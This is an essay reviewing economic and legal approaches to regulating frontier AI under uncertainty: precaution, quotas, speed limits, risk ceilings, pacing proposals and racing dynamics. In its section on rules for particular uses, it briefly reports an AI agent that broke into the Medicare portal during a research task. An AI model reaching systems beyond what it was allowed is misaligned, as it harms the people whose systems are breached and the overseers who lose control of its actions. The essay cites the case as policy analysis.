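Nassim Taleb and four co-authors offered a different defence of the precautionary principle in 2014. They would reserve it for harm that could spread through a whole system and end in ruin, such as human extinction. They thought that genetically modified crops met this test but that a nuclear accident didn't, because its damage would stay fairly local. They also argued that a lack of observed harm doesn't show that a complex system is safe, because scientists' models cover only part of reality.

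A central argument for the precautionary principle is that some losses are irreversible. Average winnings are a useful guide for a gambler who can lose $100 and play again, but a society that repeatedly risks extinction can't make up for one loss with later gains. If each new AI model carries an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction after 1,000 models is about 63 per cent.

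This argument is powerful, but its conclusion depends on the risk staying the same from one release to the next. If the first model carries a 1 per cent risk and each later model carries half the risk of the one before, the total never reaches 2 per cent, however many models developers release. Avoiding AI also wouldn't reduce the risk of ruin to zero, since humanity would still face engineered diseases and nuclear war. The argument is therefore a better case for limiting total risk over many releases than for banning any release with some risk.

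AI fits Taleb's criteria better than nuclear power does, at least when developers publish a model's weights, because one flaw can affect every copy.

### Tokson's case for precaution

Tokson would apply maximin to AI, and he prefers meaningful regulation now to waiting for better evidence. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most capable models. He describes it as a small step in the right direction.

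Basic requirements leave the worst outcome as bad as before, so maximin, which ranks policies by their worst outcomes, gives no reason to adopt them. Phillips-Robins makes the same objection about pandemics, since no available policy rules out the worst pandemic.

Tokson also accepts that regulation might be unjustified if officials judge that the uncertain benefits of AI outweigh its uncertain harms. This is a sensible concession, but it means officials have to weigh benefits against harms after all. His argument is most convincing as a defence of the weak version, because he shows that a regulator needn't wait for an exact probability.

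### Stop, watch or proceed

A regulator can make two mistakes with a new model: stopping a safe one and releasing a dangerous one. Signal detection theory, which engineers first used to distinguish aircraft from noise on radar screens, offers a way to balance the two. Suppose a test gives each model a danger score, and the regulator stops any model that scores above a threshold. The best threshold depends on the ratio of the expected costs of the two mistakes:

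R = (chance that the model is safe × cost of stopping a safe model) ÷ (chance that it is dangerous × cost of releasing a dangerous model)

The regulator should stop a model if its score is more than R times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one. When R is low, even weak signs of danger justify stopping the model.

For example, suppose wrongly stopping a safe model costs $1 billion and releasing a dangerous one costs $1 trillion. The test scores of safe and dangerous models follow bell curves of equal width, with averages half a standard deviation apart on a weak test and three standard deviations apart on a strong one. The table shows the share of models the regulator should expect to stop.

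| Chance of danger | R | Weak test: safe models | Weak test: dangerous models | Strong test: safe models | Strong test: dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 23% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 40% | 60% | 7% | 93% |
| 0.01% | 10 | Nearly 0% | Nearly 0% | 1% | 77% |

With the weak test, the regulator should stop almost every model if the chance of danger is 1 per cent and allow almost every model if it is 0.01 per cent. In both cases it can act without waiting for the test, because almost no result would change the decision. Between these probabilities, it should wait and monitor because the decision depends on the evidence. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can therefore justify precaution when the evidence is poor, without maximin.

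The same reasoning can also justify permissiveness, which helps to explain why people disagree so sharply about AI. If the test reveals almost nothing, someone who puts the danger at 0.11 per cent should stop every model, while someone who puts it at 0.09 per cent should allow every model. A better test would bring their policies closer together even if their beliefs stayed the same.

The strong precautionary principle in effect treats the loss from releasing a dangerous model as infinite, which makes R zero. Some advocates of innovation make the opposite mistake. They would let developers release anything until someone proves serious harm, as if the loss from stopping a safe model were infinite.

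A limited trial can also change the decision. If it caps the possible loss at $100 billion instead of $1 trillion, R rises from 0.1 to about 1 when the chance of danger is 1 per cent, and the regulator can watch what happens instead of stopping the model immediately. But R is very hard to estimate for a general-purpose model, because the regulator would have to consider everything that careless or malicious users might do with it, possibly in combination with other tools.

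### Rules for particular uses

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) argues that regulators can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee. The EU and the United States have relied on risk management, in which companies identify possible failures and control them in advance. Howell thinks this worked for older AI but not for generative models, whose behaviour varies endlessly and which people use in complicated social settings. She would write separate rules for particular uses, expect some harm as people learn, and rely on compensation and insurance when it happens.

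Her approach suits ordinary harms. A regulator of medical chatbots can study bad advice and make hospitals check for it, without imposing the same duties on a chatbot that recommends films. Injured patients can often receive compensation. The approach is much weaker for catastrophes, because developers can't pay for the damage, insurers can't easily pool the risk, and human extinction would leave no one to compensate.

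Rules for particular uses can also fail to cover what a general-purpose system does. OpenAI's agent had the harmless task of researching medical spending when it broke into the Medicare portal. A regulator writing rules for research assistants might never have thought of that. A general rule limiting which systems an untested agent can access wouldn't have required anyone to predict the breach.

### Resilience as a precaution

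Society can also prepare to withstand failures that regulators don't prevent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard such resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect AI to transform society, but at a speed that depends more on how people and organisations change than on what the technology can do.

Resilience could include manual controls at water plants or spare capacity in hospitals. Sunstein counts such measures as precautions, not as alternatives to precaution. They often protect against several dangers. If AI creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion power failure, a backup that halves the damage is worth $50 million. If storms and hostile states bring the total chance to 1 in 100, the same backup is worth $500 million, and the regulator no longer has to settle the argument about AI before buying it.

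If organisations adopt AI slowly, they may have time to prepare. Slow adoption helps less against deliberate attacks, because an attacker can use a new model before hospitals and power companies have adapted to it. Resilience can't reverse extinction, although it might stop a smaller disaster from leading to it.

### How American guidance has changed

American agencies follow Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's instructions for analysing new regulations, rather than a general precautionary principle. The 2003 version allows an agency that lacks data to consider deferring a decision while it studies the problem, but warns that delay has costs. Sunstein points out that the agency would often need the missing data to calculate those costs too.

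In 2022, Phillips-Robins proposed adding explicit guidance on catastrophic and existential risks. He observed that no public regulatory assessment had tried to calculate the value of regulating misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with people's. Cordes (2026), one of eight experts the government invited to review a draft of the new circular, thinks research had advanced enough by 2023 to justify a substantial update. OMB issued the new version on 9 November 2023, and it took effect on 1 March 2024 (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, 2023).

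The 2023 version also gave more weight to future benefits. The 2003 version had agencies discount them at 3 and 7 per cent a year, while the new one used 2 per cent as its main rate. Preventing a $1 billion loss in thirty years is worth $131 million today at 7 per cent and $552 million at 2 per cent.

*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, a White House executive order of 31 January 2025, directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 version. The Center for Progressive Reform, which supports stronger regulation, confirms that the 2023 revisions are no longer in effect.

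The order also requires agencies to identify at least ten regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset its cost. It exempts rules that relate to national security, which might include some AI rules. The offset ignores benefits, so an AI rule that isn't exempt and cost companies $400 million a year would need $400 million of savings elsewhere, even if it prevented $34 billion of harm a year.

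A further order in May 2025 discourages agencies from planning for remote dangers. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *President Signs EO to Restore Gold Standard for Science* quotes its restriction on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios". Agencies may rely on these only where the law requires it or they are otherwise pertinent. A catastrophe with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening is arguably highly unlikely, but it is also pertinent to a rule meant to prevent it. Officials could therefore use the wording to include such a risk or to leave it out.

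### Adding judgment to the numbers

Phillips-Robins would keep cost-benefit analysis but stop agencies from relying on it alone. When an estimate depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, the agency would also have to explain in words why the policy makes sense. Each relevant agency would send the White House an annual plan describing the catastrophic risks in its field, experts' estimates of them and proposals to reduce them. An agency couldn't ignore a risk just because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold.

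He rejects maximin partly because it would block useful products. In his example, maximin would forbid a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives, because there is a 0.001 per cent chance that trials have missed a serious long-term problem. Requiring dangers to pass a threshold of plausibility doesn't solve this, because the regulator needs probabilities to set the threshold.

But he doesn't trust the numbers completely either. One reason is Weitzman's dismal theorem, and another is that a small chance of preventing extinction can outweigh every ordinary benefit. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner estimated that extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. By that estimate, a programme with a 1-in-20,000 chance of preventing extinction is worth as much as one certain to save 3,000 lives, valued at $10 million each. Nobody could easily tell whether the programme's true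 chance was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 20 million.

Phillips-Robins suggests treating enormous claimed benefits with more suspicion. Suppose an agency knows that the value of similar programmes follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $1 billion. It receives an estimate of a new programme's benefit, with a standard error as large as the estimate. If the estimate is $1 billion, the agency should expect a benefit of $500 million. If the estimate is $10 billion, it should expect only $99 million, and if it is $100 billion, only $10 million, because a larger estimate is more likely to be a mistake.

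Discounting large estimates on the assumption that programmes' benefits follow a bell curve is a useful defence against exaggerated claims, but it treats enormous benefits as very rare. If benefits are heavy-tailed, enormous ones are more common, and the agency should discount large estimates much less. A regulator who had used the bell curve before 2020 might have dismissed a correct estimate of the benefits of preventing Covid-19. Asking for a written explanation is safer than reducing every large estimate by formula, because outsiders can examine how the programme is supposed to prevent the disaster.

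Sunstein suggests another compromise, based on experiments about sharing income. Most participants chose the highest average income, provided that nobody fell below a minimum. A regulator could choose the policy with the lowest average cost among those that keep the risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. In the earlier example, the high estimate of the risk was 5 per cent under lax enforcement and 1 per cent under strict enforcement. A ceiling of 2 per cent would require strict enforcement, even though lax enforcement had the lower average cost. A ceiling of 0.5 per cent would rule out both, and the regulator would have to find a safer policy or accept a higher ceiling.

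## Which rules hold up when the regulator's estimates are wrong?

Sunstein's ceiling fixes how much risk a regulator will accept but leaves the cost of staying below it uncertain. With a fine, companies know roughly what a violation will cost them, but the regulator has to guess how many they will commit at that price. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares the two approaches.

### Charges and limits

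A regulator can charge companies for a harmful activity or limit how much of it they do. It could get the same result either way if it knew what the activity was worth to a company, but the choice matters when only the company knows this.

Suppose a developer deploys AI agents in batches, and the nth batch is worth either 24 − n or 16 − n million dollars, with equal probability. If every batch does $10 million of harm, a charge of $10 million per batch leads the developer to deploy 14 batches in the first case and 6 in the second, which is best for society both times. A limit of 10 batches is too low in the first case and too high in the second, and it costs society $8 million on average.

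Now suppose the agents do no harm unless there are more than 12 batches, in which case they overload a power grid and cause a $1 billion disaster. A limit of 12 is right in both cases, but a charge of $10 million leads to disaster half the time. A charge of $12 million prevents the disaster, but if the batches have the lower value, the developer stops at 4 and society loses the next eight, which were worth $60 million.

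Weitzman found a general rule for cases where the gain and the harm from another unit change at a steady rate. On average, a charge beats a limit by

σ²(b − s) / 2b²

Here b is how fast the company's gain from another unit falls, s is how fast the harm from another unit rises, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the gain. If s is greater than b, the expression is negative and the limit is better. More uncertainty about the gain widens the gap between the two policies but doesn't change which is better. Uncertainty about the harm usually doesn't affect the comparison, because companies don't respond to it under either policy.

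This is a good argument for limits if the regulator knows roughly where the danger starts. But suppose the disaster is equally likely to start at any batch from the 1st to the 100th. For a regulator deciding in advance, each batch adds a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 billion, or $10 million of expected harm, so a charge of $10 million per batch is again best. Nobody knows how capable an AI model must be to cause a catastrophe, so regulators can't use Weitzman's result alone to choose between limits and charges for AI.

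Fines are charges in this sense, because a company that expects to pay pf for a violation treats pf as its price. Bans, licences and caps on computing power are limits, but a limit enforced only by a fine works as a charge. If each batch above the limit of 12 carries an expected fine of $2 million, the developer with the more valuable batches deploys 22.

### When the developer learns in private

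In *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), the regulator knows even less. A developer irreversibly scales up a technology that may be safe or dangerous, and learns about the danger as it goes. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether there is anything to learn. Given the same evidence, the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would, perhaps because other people bear some of the harm.

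Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each policy by how it performs under the worst possible learning process, which is a form of maximin. Under the best policy, the developer pays a fixed fee to take part, pays nothing more as it scales up, and must stop at a hard quota.

For example, suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the technology is safe. Each level of development earns the developer $1 billion if the technology is safe and costs the developer $2 billion if it is dangerous. The regulator counts the same gains and losses, plus damage of 0.1 × l² billion dollars at level l if the technology is dangerous. With no new information, the regulator would stop at level 10.

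The paper's formula sets the quota at level 20, where the combined expected gain of the developer and the regulator is highest. It sets the fee at $8 billion, the developer's entire expected gain. The quota is higher than 10 because the regulator values the revenue. Raising the quota for revenue is hard to defend when the risk is a catastrophe, since money can't replace lives. If the regulator gives revenue little weight, as the paper allows, the quota falls towards 10.

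Below the quota, the developer pays nothing for extra development, whereas the standard model charges for expected harm. A charge on each level of development could make the developer stop when the regulator would rather it continued. The developer is more eager to continue than the regulator, so without a charge it stops early only when the news is bad enough that the regulator would also want to stop.

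### Why a run without disasters is dangerous

A developer that scales up without a disaster becomes more confident. This is a problem for the regulator when the developer is confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same evidence, would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism.

Suppose the regulator in the example replaces the quota with a tax of $0.4 billion per level. The following figures show how confident the developer and the regulator would each need to be that the technology is safe before going further, if they ignore what they might learn later.

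| Level reached | Developer continues above | Regulator would continue above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 80% |
| 50 | 80% | 92% |
| 100 | 80% | 96% |

The tax works at level 10 but can fail at higher levels. Suppose half of all dangerous technologies would have shown signs of danger by level 50. A developer that reaches level 50 without seeing any is 89 per cent confident that its technology is safe and continues, even though the next level has an expected cost to society of about $0.44 billion. The damage grows with each level, so the regulator would need more and more confidence to let the developer continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator's losses under such a tax can grow without limit if the technology can keep advancing.

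A tax that rises steeply enough would also stop the developer. In this example it would have to reach about $0.77 billion per level by level 50, and the regulator could calculate that figure only if it knew how fast the damage grows. A hard quota is the extreme case of such a tax, jumping from zero to a prohibitive amount.

A serious drawback of the quota is that it also stops developers with excellent evidence of safety, because the regulator can't distinguish them from developers that were merely lucky. A regulator that gathers its own evidence can raise or lower the quota in response, which is a good reason to pay for expert staff. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their policy to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under relaxed rules. More than 50 jurisdictions had sandboxes for financial technology by 2020, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for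 AI.

### Speed limits

The 2024 policy limits how far a technology can go, while *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how fast it should get there. In its model, people learn about the technology by waiting as well as by using it, and an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee. In each period, the regulator caps the technology's scale at the level the regulator would choose based on its own evidence. The developer pays nothing below the cap and can't pay to exceed it.

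A regulator might, for instance, let this year's largest training run use three times as much computing power as last year's. It could allow ten times as much after a year of reassuring tests, or no increase after a serious incident.

If the developer knew nothing that the regulator didn't, the regulator could do no better than choose the path itself. A developer with private information may go more slowly than the cap allows, either because it has learned something bad or because it wants to learn more first. Society does at least as well from that caution as it would if the developer went up to the cap, because society has more to lose than the developer. The guarantee therefore holds whatever the developer learns, and for any developer whose share of the benefits is larger than its share of the harm.

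Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, of the rules with the best guarantee, this adaptive limit is the only one a regulator will always want to keep. Suppose the regulator instead announces a five-year quota to protect against a particular danger, which researchers rule out in the second year. Keeping the quota would waste three years of benefits, so the regulator will want to drop it. Developers will expect this and may change their behaviour to influence what replaces it. An adaptive limit avoids this problem because each year's cap is the one the regulator wants that year.

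However, the proof assumes that the regulator's goals stay the same. Real regulators face elections and lobbying, and an agency that can relax a limit after good news can also do so under pressure from a minister. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

A speed limit also gives people time to make the technology safer. Whether that time is worthwhile depends on how much protection safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Gan asks what a regulator can promise without knowing this. The first promise is that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling, and the second is that no advance in AI will arrive more than a year late, because a longer delay might let a foreign rival overtake.

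Gan measures risk by its hazard, the monthly rate at which catastrophe occurs if it hasn't happened yet. The risk of operating a model is the state hazard, and the risk of creating a more capable one is the step hazard. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

h is the state hazard with no safety knowledge, and k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

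The most capable model must also stay below the ceiling, c. Its state hazard alone is h × e^(−S), so S must reach at least ln(h/c). Dividing that by the fastest possible rate of learning gives the minimum learning time:

minimum time = ln(h/c) ÷ (a × r)

In this formula, r is the assumed rate of learning when all computing goes to safety research, and a is the true productivity of safety research divided by its assumed productivity.

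In Gan's scenario, h is 2.82 a month for the final model, so without protection it would cause a catastrophe in about eleven days on average. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month. Safety research must therefore make the model 57 times safer, which requires S to reach 4.05. With r at 0.236 a month, that takes at least 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, or 30 with the permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed (17.2/30), no rule can keep risk under the ceiling without exceeding the permitted delay.

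That condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a developer can't spend all its computing on safety and still build the final model. Gan therefore looks for a workable policy, in which the developer does only safety research for the first year while its computing power quadruples. It then repeats the full-speed development path with an eighth of its computing instead of half, and spends the rest on safety. The developer keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69.

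| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out | Can it keep both promises? | Loss of service value over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% |
| 1 | Yes, with a shorter period of learning | 4.1% |

At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe over the whole period, compared with 75 per cent in the full-speed scenario. Customers would lose all service for 30 months, and it is hard to imagine any company accepting that. A regulator with better evidence about safety research could ask for much less. If it could rule out any productivity below the assumed value, 7.5 months of learning would be enough, and the developer could serve some customers afterwards.

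### When slowing down helps

A pause reduces risk only if the protection it adds outweighs the danger of the model already running. If development later resumes exactly as before, a short pause reduces total hazard by mA − w each month, where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard of the current model.

At the start of the scenario, with safety research at its usual share of computing, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, which is roughly 8 per cent of the hazard ahead. Starting the same pause from about month 16 onwards makes things worse, because the current model is already very dangerous and there is less danger ahead to prevent. Later pauses look better if stronger models speed up safety research and early discoveries stop working on the stronger models. In one version with both assumptions, the best time to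 begin a year's pause is month 9.

Weitzman's comparison also applies when the regulator chooses what to fix. Fixing the share of computing for each purpose determines when capabilities arrive but leaves the risk uncertain, whereas a ceiling on the hazard leaves the delay uncertain. In Gan's simulations, a ceiling that delays development by 12 months when safety research is as productive as assumed delays it by 25 months when research is half as productive and by 52 months when it is a quarter as productive. A rule that fixes shares of computing would delay development by a year in every case, but if safety research achieved nothing, the rule would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points because dangerous models would be running for longer.

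A monthly ceiling can also allow a high total risk. If the hazard stayed at 0.0492 for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 per cent, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's policy carries much less risk because its hazard is far below the ceiling for most of the period. A budget for total hazard would limit the total risk directly, and I think it would be better, although a regulator would find total hazard no easier to measure.

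### Where the numbers come from

Gan's main inputs are one group's judgments, taken from *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. The group supplied the 18 months, the 75 per cent risk and the estimate that strict risk limits could reduce that risk to about 40 per cent. It presented these figures as an example and said it was "highly uncertain" about how fast AI would develop and how hard alignment would be.

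Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause in development would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 are therefore fractions of a guessed value. They don't change if the full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 per cent, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

The result also depends heavily on whether safety knowledge lasts. If half of it stops applying as models advance, a policy of learning first works only if safety research is more productive than Gan assumed. The formula for the minimum learning time is still useful, because it shows what a regulator would have to find out before promising anything.

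### Proposals for pacing

The AI Futures Project describes four ways for the American government to slow, or "pace", the most advanced AI:

- A temporary pause in improving the most capable models.
- Minimum shares of computing for outside customers and for safety research, such as 70 and 25 per cent.
- A rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research.
- A cap on the existential risk each company may create, such as 1 per cent a month.

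The risk cap is closest to what a regulator cares about, and it rewards a company for choosing a safer design as well as for slowing down. But a cap of 1 per cent a month is extremely permissive. Per hour, it is about 14,000 times the limit in American aviation rules, which require the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

Outside assessors would have to estimate the risk, and companies would press them for low estimates. Suppose they estimate a company's risk of causing a catastrophe at 1 per cent a month and approve it, when the true risk is 3 per cent. Over 30 months, the chance of a catastrophe from that company is 60 per cent, rather than the 26 per cent implied by their estimate. By December 2026 the group had decided that pacing by assessed risk was not the right method for now, and it favoured limits on the computing used for AI research.

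Inspectors can measure computing more objectively, but they may struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results from their safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would be funding discoveries that its rivals could copy. But if companies have to publish too much, they may keep their best models and methods out of safety research, which would make the research less useful.

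### Can a regulator enforce a hard quota?

The quotas in both of Koh and Sanguanmoo's papers carry an infinite penalty, which is a mathematical device. Koh and Sanguanmoo note in the 2024 paper that any penalty large enough to deter the developer would work equally well. But the law may not allow a penalty that large. Suppose exceeding the quota is worth $10 billion to a developer. If its turnover is $20 billion, the largest EU fine is $600 million, so the developer would exceed the quota even if it were certain to be caught. If its turnover is $400 billion, the largest fine is $12 billion, and the regulator would need at least an 83 per cent chance of detecting the violation to deter it.

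A government can enforce a hard quota only if it can stop the activity itself, for example by cutting off a data centre's chips or electricity. An order to withdraw a product comes too late if creating the model is itself dangerous. Large training runs are easier to find than most violations because they need huge numbers of chips. The AI laws in the EU, California and New York don't set hard quotas.

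Gan assumes that developers comply. If three companies contributed equally to the danger, two followed the policy that leaves an 8 per cent risk, and the third continued at full speed, the total risk would be about 40 per cent by a rough calculation. Most of the benefit therefore depends on detecting and stopping the last violator.

Some pacing rules would be easier to check. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each new version of a model. The developer could use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. An auditor who found an unregistered version in use would have clear evidence of a violation, without having to judge how dangerous the version was. Someone would still need access to see which models the company's researchers were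 using.

### Racing developers and countries

In Gan's model the rival only sets a deadline and doesn't react. In a real race, how careful each side can be without falling behind depends on the other. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) and found that more teams, more hostility between them, and better information about who is ahead can each increase the danger. The effect of information is a problem for regulators, because publishing test scores helps the public but also lets each developer see how close its rivals are.

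A simple race between two teams shows why caution is hard to maintain. Let s be the leader's chance of building very capable AI without a disaster, and let d be its lead. Caution slows a team down, so the follower can win only by accepting a lower chance of success, just under s − d. The follower values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and the leader's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. It will cut corners to win if

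s − d > (1 − e) × s, or s > d/e

A leader that wants to stay ahead must therefore keep its chance of success at or below d/e. Suppose the lead, d, is 0.3. If each team thinks the other's victory is as bad as a disaster, e is 1 and the chance of success is at most 30 per cent. If e is 0.5, it is at most 60 per cent. If the teams are level, neither can take any precautions without falling behind.

Now suppose e is 1 and a government makes only the leader meet a standard of 80 per cent. The follower then wins, and its chance of success is just under 50 per cent. The world is safer than before, but the leader's government considers the follower's win as bad as a disaster, so it is unlikely to pass such a rule. A rule that binds both teams raises the chance of success to 80 per cent and keeps the leader in front.

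Two developers in the same country can get such a rule from their government, but rival countries would need a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. This agreement is close to an international hard quota, and it relies on verification because the countries don't trust each other. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a separate AI Futures Project proposal to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040.

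In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His November sequel, *Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so Lifland thinks such a long slowdown probably requires an international agreement.

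### What Anthropic's delay achieved

Anthropic has tried slowing down on its own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

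Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving AI. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of how much each measure would delay AI progress. The estimates for waiting periods assume that companies observe the wait for every new model while AI is speeding up its own development.

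| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |

The pretraining delay has so little effect in the model because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, since researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result isn't independent support for its estimates.

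Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate, and it would certainly do little to slow AI down. At the rate Gan assumes, with safety research at its usual share of computing, three extra days would remove less than 1 per cent of later risk, while a real six-week delay in dangerous capabilities would remove about 11 per cent.

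But counting days leaves out the delay's stated purpose. Better security could prevent the theft of a model even if the next one arrives on almost the same date. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety. This shift could matter more than the delay, though outsiders can't easily check how much safety work it produces. The delay is also voluntary, so it doesn't bind Anthropic's rivals, and Anthropic can end it at any time.
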